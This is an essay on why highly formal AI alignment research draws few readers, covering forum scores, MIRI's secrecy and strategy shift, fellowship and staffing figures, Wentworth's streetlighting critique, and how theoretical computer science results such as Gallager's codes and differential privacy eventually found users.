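Some EA Forum users thought a high score was a useful sign that a general reader would enjoy a post, and that a low score on a niche post meant very little. That works only if nobody reads a low score as criticism, and new authors often do. A high score isn't a reliable sign of quality either. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah reports seeing a fairly highly upvoted post with basically wrong reasoning once or twice a month.

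Authors on LessWrong disagree about whether effort raises a post's score. One spent about a month on two posts about social status, which scored 71 and 36, then wrote three posts in a few hours each, which scored 57, 60 and 121. In the discussion of eukaryote's *Writing advice* (2025), which explains why quick posts often beat laborious ones, another author gave mixed figures. A carefully written post on a narrow point about genetic fitness got 57 points and a low-effort one about bad vibes got 163, but a laborious book summary got 336. This author had written the successful high-effort posts specifically for LessWrong readers. A third commenter's most laborious posts were nearly always the most popular. So voters don't seem to punish effort, but they mostly reward subjects that many of them care about, and few formal results are on such subjects.

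### Why researchers keep their comments private

At a research retreat in 2019, Wei Dai noticed that the vast majority of the alignment researchers there posted little or nothing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Dai's post about it, *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019), drew explanations from several people who preferred to talk elsewhere.

Many of the contributors mentioned time. Shah and another researcher had been discussing impact measures (ways to penalise an AI for large side effects) on the forum. They switched to private messages and, by Shah's estimate, understood each other about five times faster. In a chat, Shah could make a claim without defending it and explain only the points they disagreed on, whereas a forum comment had to make sense to strangers. Another contributor worried that quick comments would contain mistakes that people would excuse in conversation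 but hold against the writer online. A third stayed away because the votes interfered with their own sense of which research was good.

Shah complained mainly that most replies came from people with what Shah loosely called "the MIRI viewpoint", which emphasised superintelligent systems, utility functions and precision. Shah doubted that their criticism would be useful but felt obliged to answer it. In 2019 the forum evidently suited MIRI's theorists better than it suited machine-learning researchers, which complicates the idea that it was hostile to formal research. But this also meant that the outsiders whom the theorists most needed as readers were elsewhere.

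In a later discussion about organising reviews of Alignment Forum posts, Shah predicted, without much confidence, that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether the research was worth doing rather than engage with the details. Shah gave authors detailed feedback on papers in private, and guessed that making it public would take perhaps ten times the work. Someone replied that reviewers needn't be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah accepted the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

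People can agree that a proof is valid even if they disagree about whether it matters, which should make proofs easier to review in one respect. But someone who thinks the whole research agenda is hopeless has little reason to spend a week checking one of its lemmas.

### Conference reviewers and experiments

Conferences avoid the waiting problem by assigning reviewers to each paper. There is only weak evidence that those reviewers favour experiments, as theorists often suspect. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50,289 papers from six years of ICLR. The conference accepted 30.4% of them overall, and between 18.3% and 46.0% depending on the topic.

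Papers on bandits, the mathematics of choosing repeatedly among uncertain options, had acceptance rates of 34.3% in 2025 and 32.9% in 2026. The rates for gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, were 36.4% and 34.9%. Both topics involve a lot of theory. For comparison, ten fast-growing topics, mostly related to language models, averaged 32.5% in 2026. However, Xu and colleagues didn't separate theoretical papers from experimental ones, and had no data on papers that authors never submitted because they expected rejection.

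A paper's topic affected its chances even when reviewers gave the same score. Among papers that scored about 5.0, the conference accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. The typical gap between two topics at that score was much smaller, about 6 percentage points in 2026. Still, an author who works on an unfamiliar topic can't tell in advance how decision-makers will interpret a middling score.

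NeurIPS now lets authors label a paper as "Theory". Its 2026 reviewing guidelines say that such a paper "shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments", which suggests that some reviewers had been penalizing theory papers for this. Under the guidelines, a new mathematical definition can also count as a contribution. But both sample theory papers in *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026* prove results about neural networks. An author with a theorem about an ideal agent's beliefs still has to convince reviewers that the problem is worth solving.

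In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares complained that he knew of no venue in AI for a paper whose main message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now a little less confused. He also apologised that all the papers he had written for academic publication poorly explained what the confusion had been. If he was right, trying to please conference reviewers had made the papers harder for everyone else to appreciate.

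### Hiring and mentoring

For people starting their careers, jobs probably matter more than reviews. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers strongly preferred "Iterators", people who can quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. Iterators also ranked first in MATS's 2024 report, both at large AI companies and at small safety organisations.

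*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that employers trusted their own experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than credentials or publications. A formal researcher can get such a recommendation only from the few senior people who understand the work. Barnes also reports that leaders of safety organisations strongly advised applicants to publish projects and posts. Someone who spends two months learning what an sa-measure is may have nothing to publish.

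Competition makes this worse. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to finish research fellowships in 2026, and many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS itself offers theory places, and *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for its summer 2026 programme:

| Stage | Chose "Empirical" | Chose "Theory" |
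|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,683 | 687 |
| Reached review by mentors | 638 | 229 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 147 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 107 | 36 |

The success rates are fairly close, at 6.4% for people who chose Empirical and 5.2% for people who chose Theory. But applicants could choose several tracks, and MATS made only 126 offers in all, so at least 17 of the 36 people in the last column must have chosen Empirical too, and some of the 36 may be doing experiments. For the empirical track, mathematics made up a fifth of the technical score and about 7% of the total, compared with 17.5% for machine-learning engineering. That is a sensible way to choose people for experiments, but it also gives students with limited time a reason to study engineering over mathematics.

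MATS asks for "serious mathematical maturity" in its theory track, which includes agent foundations. It warns that theory usually takes longer to produce results, and expects many fellows to continue their work after the ten-week programme. Abram Demski mentors one of the groups. In 2024, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski reported having neither a job nor a grant because MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team.

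Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected "Connectors", people who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. This could help formal researchers, though people with original experimental programmes would equally count as Connectors.

Short timelines discourage slow work even where jobs exist. In a 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast put human-level AI nine years away, and in its 2024 strategy update MIRI doubted that technical alignment research would produce useful results in time unless governments slow AI down. In the model, this lowers p. If a theory needs ten years to become useful and a reader sees a 30% chance of having that long, a 10% chance that the theorem matters falls to 3%. Discounting slow work in this way may be reasonable given the evidence, but critics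 worry that the same time pressure draws researchers towards easier problems.

### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness in AI.

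MIRI had several reasons for keeping some of its research private. A better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and researchers said they thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about that before sharing an idea with colleagues. Explaining unfinished work also took time they would rather spend on research. Soares thought outsiders were getting little from the work already published, since he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood the motivation. Even for public work, MIRI encouraged its researchers to treat exposition as secondary.

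MIRI expected substantial drawbacks from keeping research private. It would get less feedback from outside researchers, find it harder to recruit and judge new staff, and give donors less evidence that the work deserved support. Soares accepted these drawbacks partly because he expected the ideas to become simpler with time. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Soares was recommending the waiting strategy to his readers. But Maxwell had read Faraday's work, and nobody outside MIRI could read the research it kept private.

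It is hard to say how much engagement the policy prevented. Most academics and companies had ignored MIRI's work when it was public, and only a few outsiders, such as Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, had engaged with it. The policy also mainly covered a new programme that involved writing software. One MIRI-funded researcher reported publishing nearly everything as before, and Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesianism openly in 2020. Still, with so few outside readers, losing even a handful would matter a great deal. By December 2020 Soares had concluded that the new programme had largely failed. Because MIRI had withheld the technical details, outsiders had little basis for checking that judgement or salvaging anything useful.

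### Experimental papers go unread too

None of these incentives guarantees that an experimental paper will be read. ICLR had 18,790 submissions in 2026, up from 2,978 in 2021. If it accepted about 30% of them, someone reading five papers a week would need more than 21 years to finish the roughly 5,600 accepted. An experimental paper is usually easier to skim than a formal one because a reader can get the main result from a chart, but its author is still competing with thousands of others for readers' time.

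Some difficult posts do attract long, knowledgeable discussions, as the introduction to infra-Bayesianism and Matolcsi's criticism of the theory did. A small audience can also include an important reader. eukaryote once summarised an 83-page report on biosecurity, and very few people cared, but one of them was a major biosecurity funder who had wanted to know what was in the report without reading all of it.

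## How low engagement changes what the field works on

One interested funder can keep an unpopular line of research going, but the research also needs readers who correct mistakes, extend results and take over when somebody leaves. Formal alignment research has few such readers, partly because so few people work on it.

### Staff and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 620 full-time equivalents at organisations doing technical AI safety research in September 2025. The same author estimated about 300 for 2022. Three groups, which make up 1.3% of the 2025 total, come under agent foundations: Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. The Alignment Research Center, which works on heuristic explanations, has another four. Organisations classed under interpretability have 122 people, and those under evaluations have 100.

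The count is rough. It lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and has no row for the researchers who left MIRI in 2024. A commenter pointed out that it also leaves out academics who work on safety outside safety organisations. But even if the true figure for agent foundations were three times as high, it would still be under 4% of the total.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates staff by research area and names funders. These are some of its entries:

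| Research area | What people do | Full-time staff | Funders listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models to improve their behaviour | Over 500 | Most of the industry |
| Monitoring concepts | Look for signs of deception and the like in a model's internal activity | 50–100 | Coefficient Giving, Anthropic, academic groups |
| Developmental interpretability | Study how structure forms in a network during training | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
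| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method works given enough resources | 5–10 | UK AI Security Institute |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how minds form concepts, and when those concepts translate between minds | 1–10 | None |
| Heuristic explanations | Define and find explanations of a network's behaviour | 1–10 | None |
| Tiling agents | Work out when an agent that modifies itself stays safe | 1–10 | None |
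| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop infra-Bayesianism and related theory | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |

Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, and ARIA is a British public research funder. The three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda have four funders between them, so a theory that hardly anyone reads can still attract money. "None" in the table may only mean that the reviewers found no funder in the two hours they spent on the entry. According to their *Methodology* page, they don't collect funding amounts, so the table can't show what share of the money goes to theory.

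The review's *Theory* page lists 65 papers and posts in nine areas, out of roughly 800 links in the whole review. Some of the 65 are prose, so formal research makes up an even smaller share.

### Mistakes and rediscoveries

A mistake in a proof or definition lasts until somebody reads closely enough to notice it. If each careful reader has a 30% chance of spotting a particular mistake, ten such readers would catch it 97% of the time. Kosoy estimated that three people fully understood infra-Bayesianism. If they included its two authors, the theory had one careful independent reader.

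The known cases fit the pattern of low engagement. The reviewer who found gaps in MIRI's proof about delayed feedback read the paper because a funder had asked for a review. David Matolcsi published the objection about torment and ice cream in early 2023, and Marcus Ogren's post on removing the restriction behind it came out more than two years later. The mathematics may have been hard, but the repair was likely to be slow anyway because so few people could attempt it.

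Formal work also receives little published criticism. Matolcsi is the only critic the 2025 review lists for either the learning-theoretic agenda or heuristic explanations. The review lists no critiques of agent foundations or tiling agents, but eight of iterative alignment. However, it lists four for natural abstractions, which is also a formal area, and none for some empirical areas, such as tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. The reviewers say that technical critiques are "somewhat rare" in every area and that they probably missed many. It is plausible that errors last longer in formal work, but nobody has measured how long they last in either formal or empirical research.

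In one clear case of rediscovery, Kosoy and Appel independently derived an update rule that two economists had published in 1993. A larger audience would probably have included someone who recognised it.

It is harder to show that outsiders have rediscovered formal alignment results. The natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly the idea that very different minds will learn the same concepts. Machine-learning researchers have proposed something similar in the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways. On the forum, one commenter treated evidence for the second hypothesis as support for the first. Another objected that a mathematical framework can be correct without showing which concepts an advanced AI will use. The ideas overlap, but the two groups may just have been asking related questions.

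Such overlaps are harder to find when researchers use different terms. When the reviewers searched for papers on alignment, they also had to search for "steerability", a competing term that some academics use.

### Depending on a few people

Abram Demski is the only person listed under tiling agents in the 2025 review, and wrote two of the area's four outputs that year. MIRI had eliminated Demski's team the year before. Demski reported losing much of the first half of 2024 to the discussions that led to this decision, and then to job and grant applications. A larger field would have had other people to continue the work during that time.

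Demski and several colleagues kept working, however. By September 2026, Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat had joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni in a new group at Resolution, an organisation that aims to automate alignment research. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes the group as continuing MIRI's research in the same spirit. The group's first projects include work on concepts and on when one agent can trust another, which was already Demski's main subject.

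The work continued after the team left MIRI, but it depended on much the same people starting again elsewhere. They plan to hire experienced researchers first and juniors later, so the next interruption would set the work back less.

Funders face a related problem when they can find few people to judge the work. Even after commissioning its own reviews, Open Philanthropy relied heavily on one enthusiastic reader for its 2017 grant to MIRI. Demski set up a page for monthly donations, partly to avoid repeatedly justifying the research in grant applications. At least one donor said they signed up partly because Demski's earlier writing had been useful. Donors like this one have read the work, so they aren't relying on reputation alone, but few are likely to have checked the proofs.

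In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, someone asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over other organisations. An employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. A donor who can't follow the mathematics can only decide whether to trust that judgement. These examples show that reputation matters a great deal in funding theory, though not necessarily more than in other research, where funders also rely on people they know. The 2025 reviewers describe the field's agendas as "less charisma-based" than a year earlier, so dependence on well-known names may be weakening.

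### MIRI's change of course

MIRI (2024) wrote in its January *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. For this reason, and because it saw that far more people had become willing to discuss the risk since ChatGPT's release, MIRI turned to informing policymakers and the public and arguing for an international halt to the most advanced AI development. In June it announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers.

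A reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter was surprised that MIRI would stop sponsoring research on problems that people would need to solve during a pause, since the point of a pause is to use the extra time for something. MIRI concluded only that parting ways "made the most sense". One possible answer is that an organisation can concentrate on winning the pause and leave the research to others, but that works only if there are others to do it.

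MIRI wasn't short of money. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, and hadn't run a formal fundraiser since 2019. It had scaled back its alignment research ambitions in 2021 and 2022, well before the team left.

MIRI also didn't give a lack of readers as a reason. By December it was saying that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. This judgement covered the entire field, including the parts with plenty of readers. More follow-up might have sped up MIRI's own research a little, but MIRI evidently didn't think a busier field would be enough.

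MIRI's decision may have had a larger effect on agent foundations than the loss of one team. A researcher MIRI had once supported wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. MIRI had started the programme and was its best-known supporter, so people who couldn't judge the mathematics had a simple reason to stop paying attention. This is one person's impression, but it is unsurprising in a field where so much depends on a few reputations.

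### Deep learning or a lack of readers?

The success of language models and shorter timelines would have moved people towards experiments even if every formal paper had been widely read. Gillen, a member of the new team, expects its work to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers efforts to delay superintelligence generally more important than technical safety research.

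The staffing figures also suggest that subject matter affects engagement more than formality does. An estimated 10 to 50 people work on developmental interpretability, which draws on singular learning theory, a difficult branch of mathematics. They apply it to trained networks, which many other researchers care about. If difficult mathematics were the main obstacle, this area should be about as small as the learning-theoretic agenda. The comparison is imperfect because much of the work in developmental interpretability is experimental.

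Some effects of low engagement predate the language-model boom. Open Philanthropy already had trouble finding reviewers in 2016, and Kosoy and Appel published in 2020 without an economist pointing them to the earlier paper. So a lack of readers probably explains much of the weak checking and the reliance on a few names, while deep learning and shorter timelines explain most of the move to language models. The two causes also reinforce each other, because each person who moves is one fewer potential reader of formal work.

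Company money also had an influence. The essay *What just happened?* argues that a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm helped the three leading AI companies push ahead in the name of safety. If so, part of the shift towards experiments reflects what companies found useful, which is not necessarily what makes AI safe.

### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024, John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, published the best-known complaint about the field's direction, *The Field of AI Alignment*. It borrows the joke about a drunk who drops his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where the light is. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are "streetlighting", or working on problems they can make progress on instead of the ones that decide whether humanity survives.

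The main explanation is a selection effect, which Wentworth illustrates with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check its answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their claims. He gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If enough newcomers make similar choices, most people in the field end up working on problems like Bob's. Wentworth concedes that this would happen whether or not Bob's problem was the right one.

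A third newcomer, Carol, gives up much sooner. She realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders how to manage without trusting the sensors at all. She can't think of anywhere to start, so within seconds she turns back to an easier problem. Afterwards she comes up with a reason why that was sensible.

Wentworth blames recruitment, mainly through student clubs, for bringing in too many people like Carol. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. Wentworth saw a promising start in ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

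Although the post partly defends formal research, Wentworth says that people other than theorists also make progress on hard problems. In the comments, Wentworth made an exception for interpretability, saying it was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

Several commenters recognised the pressure on newcomers. One thought almost all junior researchers have an incentive to keep turning out papers for longer than they should, and said short grants had delayed their own change of approach. Another had repeatedly spent months on the hard problems, alone and without funding, and burned out each time. A third reported that BlueDot, which runs a popular introductory course, had dropped its module on agent foundations. These are anecdotes, and the theory track at MATS has had hundreds of applicants, so many newcomers still want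 to do theory. Together, the anecdotes and the applications suggest that supporting such people through the years before they have anything to show is harder than attracting them.

Alice's failure also goes unrecorded, so another newcomer may spend a few months learning the same thing. One commenter suggested writing up such failures. Another recalled that cognitive neuroscientists had wasted much effort repeating studies that others had run but not published because the results were null.

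### Why work where the light is?

Wentworth assumes that most current research is useless and links to other posts for the argument. Critics challenged this assumption. One later reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability". It makes sense to work on tractable problems first if they might lead to a solution.

Tractable research also lets people discover their mistakes. One commenter called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and thought the community's biggest error had been waiting too long to experiment on real models. They said the old theory relied on assumptions, such as unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between an AI and the world, that researchers dropped once they had real systems to study. Someone replied that machine-learning theorists make such assumptions too, such as when proving that a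 large enough neural network can approximate any function, and that agent foundations researchers had been the ones trying to do without the boundary. That is a fair defence of idealisation, but it doesn't show theorists how to tell when they have idealised the wrong thing.

Theorists disagree about which alignment problems are the hard ones. Paul Christiano listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky's view of alignment. A commenter concluded that most people must be wrong about the core of the problem, and that they could spend years on an irrelevant question if they persisted despite a lack of progress. The commenter guessed that such stubbornness had historically done as much harm as streetlighting. Wentworth treats Alice's departure as a loss to the field, but staying would have been a mistake if she had misjudged which problem mattered.

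Funders have a practical reason to prefer Bob. If good theory can go years without visible results, funders can't distinguish it during that time from theory that is going nowhere. A commenter who sympathised with long-term work called this a large problem and had no solution. Another proposed having forecasters predict how much MIRI would like a piece of research in five years, so that anyone who trusted MIRI could fund the work with high forecasts. This would formalise funders' reliance on reputation. A more modest idea was to pay some new researchers for one or two years without conditions. Trying this with a few people would cost little, but a funder would still have to choose them.

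Figures from MATS, cited by a commenter, count against Wentworth's account of recruitment. The commenter said that only about 20% of MATS fellows in roughly the last four programmes had been undergraduates, and that about half were working professionals. Even Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, felt ambivalent about the conference being used in an "alignment culture war" and defended several kinds of mainstream research. But none of this refutes the selection effect itself, which requires only that funders reward visible progress.

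### Could low engagement be a good filter?

Readers who pass over formal research may be shifting effort to where it does more good. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses respect for Christiano but is sceptical of his later theoretical work, describing it as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, hacks and intuition, so alignment will probably come the same way.

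Some evidence suggests that the experimental approach is working. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become better aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes. People who trust those measures will see this as a reason to stay with experiments. Wentworth would presumably answer that the selection effect predicts progress on what people can measure, whether or not the harder problems are any closer to being solved.

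Readers who choose which formal results to study can miss valuable ones without knowing it. Suppose 5 out of 100 results are valuable and readers study 10. If they chose at random, they would find half a valuable result on average. With good judgement they might find three, but the other two would still be among the 90 that nobody studied.

Leo Gao, replying to Wentworth, described a similar pattern in machine learning. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and almost nobody noticed when the scaling laws paper first showed how predictably models improve with size. Researchers looked down on making models bigger because it wasn't novel. So even in a successful field, experts' lack of interest can be a poor guide to the value of research. Researchers soon changed their minds because larger models performed well, but no such demonstration is possible for a neglected theorem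 about ideal agents.

The two views predict different things:

| What happens | If the filter works | If it loses valuable work |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people study a neglected result | Most find they had missed little | Many come to value it |
| Reading gets much cheaper | Engagement barely changes | Follow-up work increases |
| Engineers meet a new problem | Old formal work seldom helps | They find the answer there, or unknowingly prove it again |
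| People leave formal research | They achieve more elsewhere | Their old questions later hold others up |

The evidence on careful readers is mixed. Matolcsi and most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained doubtful after studying the work, while Christiano and the reviewer of logical induction were more positive. Nobody assigned readers to results at random, so people who already liked the subject may have studied it more closely. The MIRI employee's claim that the team's ideas became foundational to discussions of agency counts slightly against the filter, though people can adopt a concept without needing the theorem behind it.

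AI tools may soon offer a better test of whether difficult notation keeps engineers from engaging with formal research. Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to use AI to speed up its research, and doesn't yet know how much this will help. If engineers still ignore difficult proofs after AI tools make them easy to follow, it will be much harder to blame the notation.

For now, low engagement with highly formal work probably does a reasonable job of steering people towards theory that bears on current systems. It is unlikely to help much in picking the best of several theories about ideal agents, because most of the people choosing what to engage with can't follow any of them.

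### Working out of fashion

Neglect has some advantages. A researcher with a small audience can stay with one question for years without following each new model release. Gillen wants curiosity to be part of the new team's motivation, because without it "it's easy to slip away from the deep confusions" that the work is supposed to resolve. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post similarly wrote that people with well-developed taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity without directly trying to solve the whole problem.

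Obscure work is also less likely to speed up AI development. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade. A theorem that no engineer reads can't advance capabilities, but also can't make AI systems safer.

These advantages come from the freedom to choose one's own problems, and researchers can have that freedom and still have readers. Demski had a good deal of privacy at MIRI and came to think that secretive research goes significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets. The researcher who described MIRI's declaration of defeat also credited MIRI with important progress in agent foundations, but thought it had suffered because it was somewhat of an echo chamber and paid too little attention to earlier research. The separate community of physicists that Wentworth proposes could easily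 develop the same problems.

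## How results in theoretical computer science found users

Theoretical computer scientists have been proving theorems since the 1930s, and engineers have built some of the results into phones, official statistics and payment systems. Computer scientists have also argued for decades about what makes people trust and use a proof.

### How mathematicians come to trust a proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that a proof alone does very little to establish a theorem. Mathematicians who think they have proved something first tell their colleagues. If the colleagues are interested, the mathematicians send a written version to referees and then to a wider audience. Readers restate the result in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs, and each use adds to confidence in it. Hardly anyone understood forcing, a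 technique in set theory, when Paul Cohen used it in 1964. Other mathematicians then translated it into algebra and found new uses for it, and by 1979 graduate students were learning it routinely.

Checking the steps of a proof doesn't always reveal a mistake. An American group and a Japanese group once announced contradictory results about the same topological object and exchanged proofs, but nobody could find a mistake in either. The Japanese group backed down only when a third group's proof agreed with the Americans.

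De Millo and colleagues argued against program verification, in which people prove that a program meets its specification. They said these proofs were long chains of trivial steps that nobody would describe to a friend or borrow ideas from, and that changing a line of code might make a proof worthless. They concluded that without the social process, verification was "bound to fail". They also pointed out that what people want from a program is informal, so someone has to judge informally whether the specification captures it.

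That last point applies equally to a formal definition of an agent. The main argument applies less directly, because the proofs in infra-Bayesianism are ordinary mathematics and contain ideas that people could retell and reuse, but there have been few people to do it.

### What computers changed

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on verification, thought the paper made some excellent observations but offered a false choice between a sensible engineering approach that ignored verification and a kind of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in. He made this complaint in a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979) in Communications of the ACM.

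Another early critic, Maurer, compared a verifier to a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. Nobody reads the compiler's output, because people trust the compiler. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) returned to this argument with thirty years of extra evidence. By then people had used proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, on the four colour theorem and the prime number theorem. Meanwhile, some proofs were becoming too difficult for human readers to check. After three years of work, the reviewers of Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres believed it was correct but couldn't check it thoroughly. Asperti and colleagues also mentioned the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up more than 10,000 pages across 500 journal articles. Researchers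 had only recently started checking one key part of it, 255 pages long, with a proof assistant.

In *Program Verification*, Vardi accepts that proofs need a social process but thinks people can confine it to the small logical core of a proof assistant, because once they trust the core, they can trust whatever it approves. An Australian team used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify seL4, the innermost part of an operating system. Vardi thinks that how much to verify is a business decision, and a dating app hardly justifies the expense. Chip makers adopted a cheaper, more automatic method called model checking by the mid-1990s because mistakes in a finished chip are very hard to correct. Tony Hoare, who had hoped in 1969 for mathematical certainty about programs, wrote in 1995 that the world "just does not suffer significantly" from the problems this research was meant to solve.

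De Millo and Lipton still defended their paper with Perlis on program verification at an online debate in 2021. According to Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), both speakers and the moderator agreed.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was too pessimistic about verification, but its description of how theorems spread still looks right. A computer can find the errors in a proof, which would have helped with the gaps in MIRI's paper on delayed feedback. But most people who gave up on infra-Bayesianism didn't know what its theorems were for. They weren't worried that the theorems were false, so checking the proofs by computer wouldn't have solved their problem.

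### Gallager's codes

Even successful results can take decades to reach users:

| Result | Introduced | Major early use | Lag | What had been missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-density parity-check codes | 1960 | Satellite television standard, 2003 | 43 years | Cheap hardware and a convincing demonstration |
| Interactive proofs | 1985 | Zcash, a digital currency, 2016 | 31 years | A simpler construction, then a customer |
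| Differential privacy | 2006 | Tables from the 2020 US census, 2021 | 15 years | A customer with a decision to make |

Noise corrupts radio and telephone signals, so engineers send extra bits that let the receiver correct the errors. In 1948 Claude Shannon calculated the fewest extra bits needed and proved that codes close to this limit exist, but he didn't show how to find them. Robert Gallager proposed a family of codes in his 1960 MIT thesis and in *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (1962).

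In these codes, many small groups of bits must each add up to an even number. Suppose bits 1, 2 and 4 form one group, and bits 3, 4 and 6 form another. The receiver gets 0 for bit 2 and 1 for bits 3 and 6, but loses bits 1 and 4. The first group is missing two bits, so the receiver starts with the second and works out that bit 4 must be 0. It can then use the first group to work out that bit 1 must also be 0. Real receivers usually have uncertain bits instead of missing ones, so they go through the groups repeatedly and improve their guesses each time.

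Gallager proved that errors become exponentially rarer as the codes get longer, assuming an ideal decoder, and he also described a practical decoder like the method above. He told MIT News that he had "a little bit of an inkling" of how good the codes were, but also suspected they might not be good, and spent a long time trying to find out. The decoder was too complicated for 1960s hardware, and apart from a few references the codes remained unknown to information theorists, according to *Turbo Coding for Satellite and Wireless Communications*.

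The revival began in 1993, when two electronics researchers, Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, presented turbo codes, which came very close to Shannon's limit. They had no theorem and had developed the codes largely by trial and error. Muriel Médard of MIT recalls that people "almost laughed them out of the room". But other researchers soon confirmed the results, and theorists began studying why repeated guessing worked so well.

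David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, and Radford Neal, a statistician and computer scientist in Toronto, invented codes and then realised that they had rediscovered Gallager's. *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes* (MacKay and Neal, 1996) reported results almost as good as those of turbo codes. MacKay also made the work easy for others to adopt. In the *Declaration of David J.C. MacKay*, which he gave as a paid witness in a patent case, he describes posting papers and software on his website, often before the papers appeared in print. He kept a copy of the site in Canada and compressed the files for people with slow connections.

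*The renaissance of Gallager's low-density parity-check codes* (Richardson and Urbanke, 2003) describes these codes as among the most intensely studied in the field. That same year, a version of them was chosen over six turbo codes for a satellite television standard, partly because engineers believed the patents on turbo codes did not cover them.

Gallager's paper was available for more than thirty years without leading to any of this. People returned to it after computers had become faster and a rival method had worked. Clearer writing might have spread the idea sooner, but nobody in 1965 could have built the decoder into a telephone.

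### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition of differential privacy in 2006. It applies to any procedure that adds randomness to statistics before releasing them. Let D and D′ be databases that differ in one person's record. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

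If ε is small, the output reveals very little about any one person's record. For a simple count, adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε is enough. The proof takes a few lines, because adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1. With ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average, which is a large error for a street with 30 residents but negligible for a city.

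The theory therefore had a simple construction from the start, and the US Census Bureau soon had a use for it. US law forbids the Bureau to publish data that identify individuals, but the Bureau also has to publish very detailed tables. In 2008 it used a variant of differential privacy for a map of commuting patterns. John Abowd, an economist who helped design that system, later became the Bureau's chief scientist. Bureau researchers then tested how well the 2010 census had protected people's privacy. From the published tables, they reconstructed a record for each of about 309 million residents and matched these with commercial data. By their estimate, they correctly identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census.

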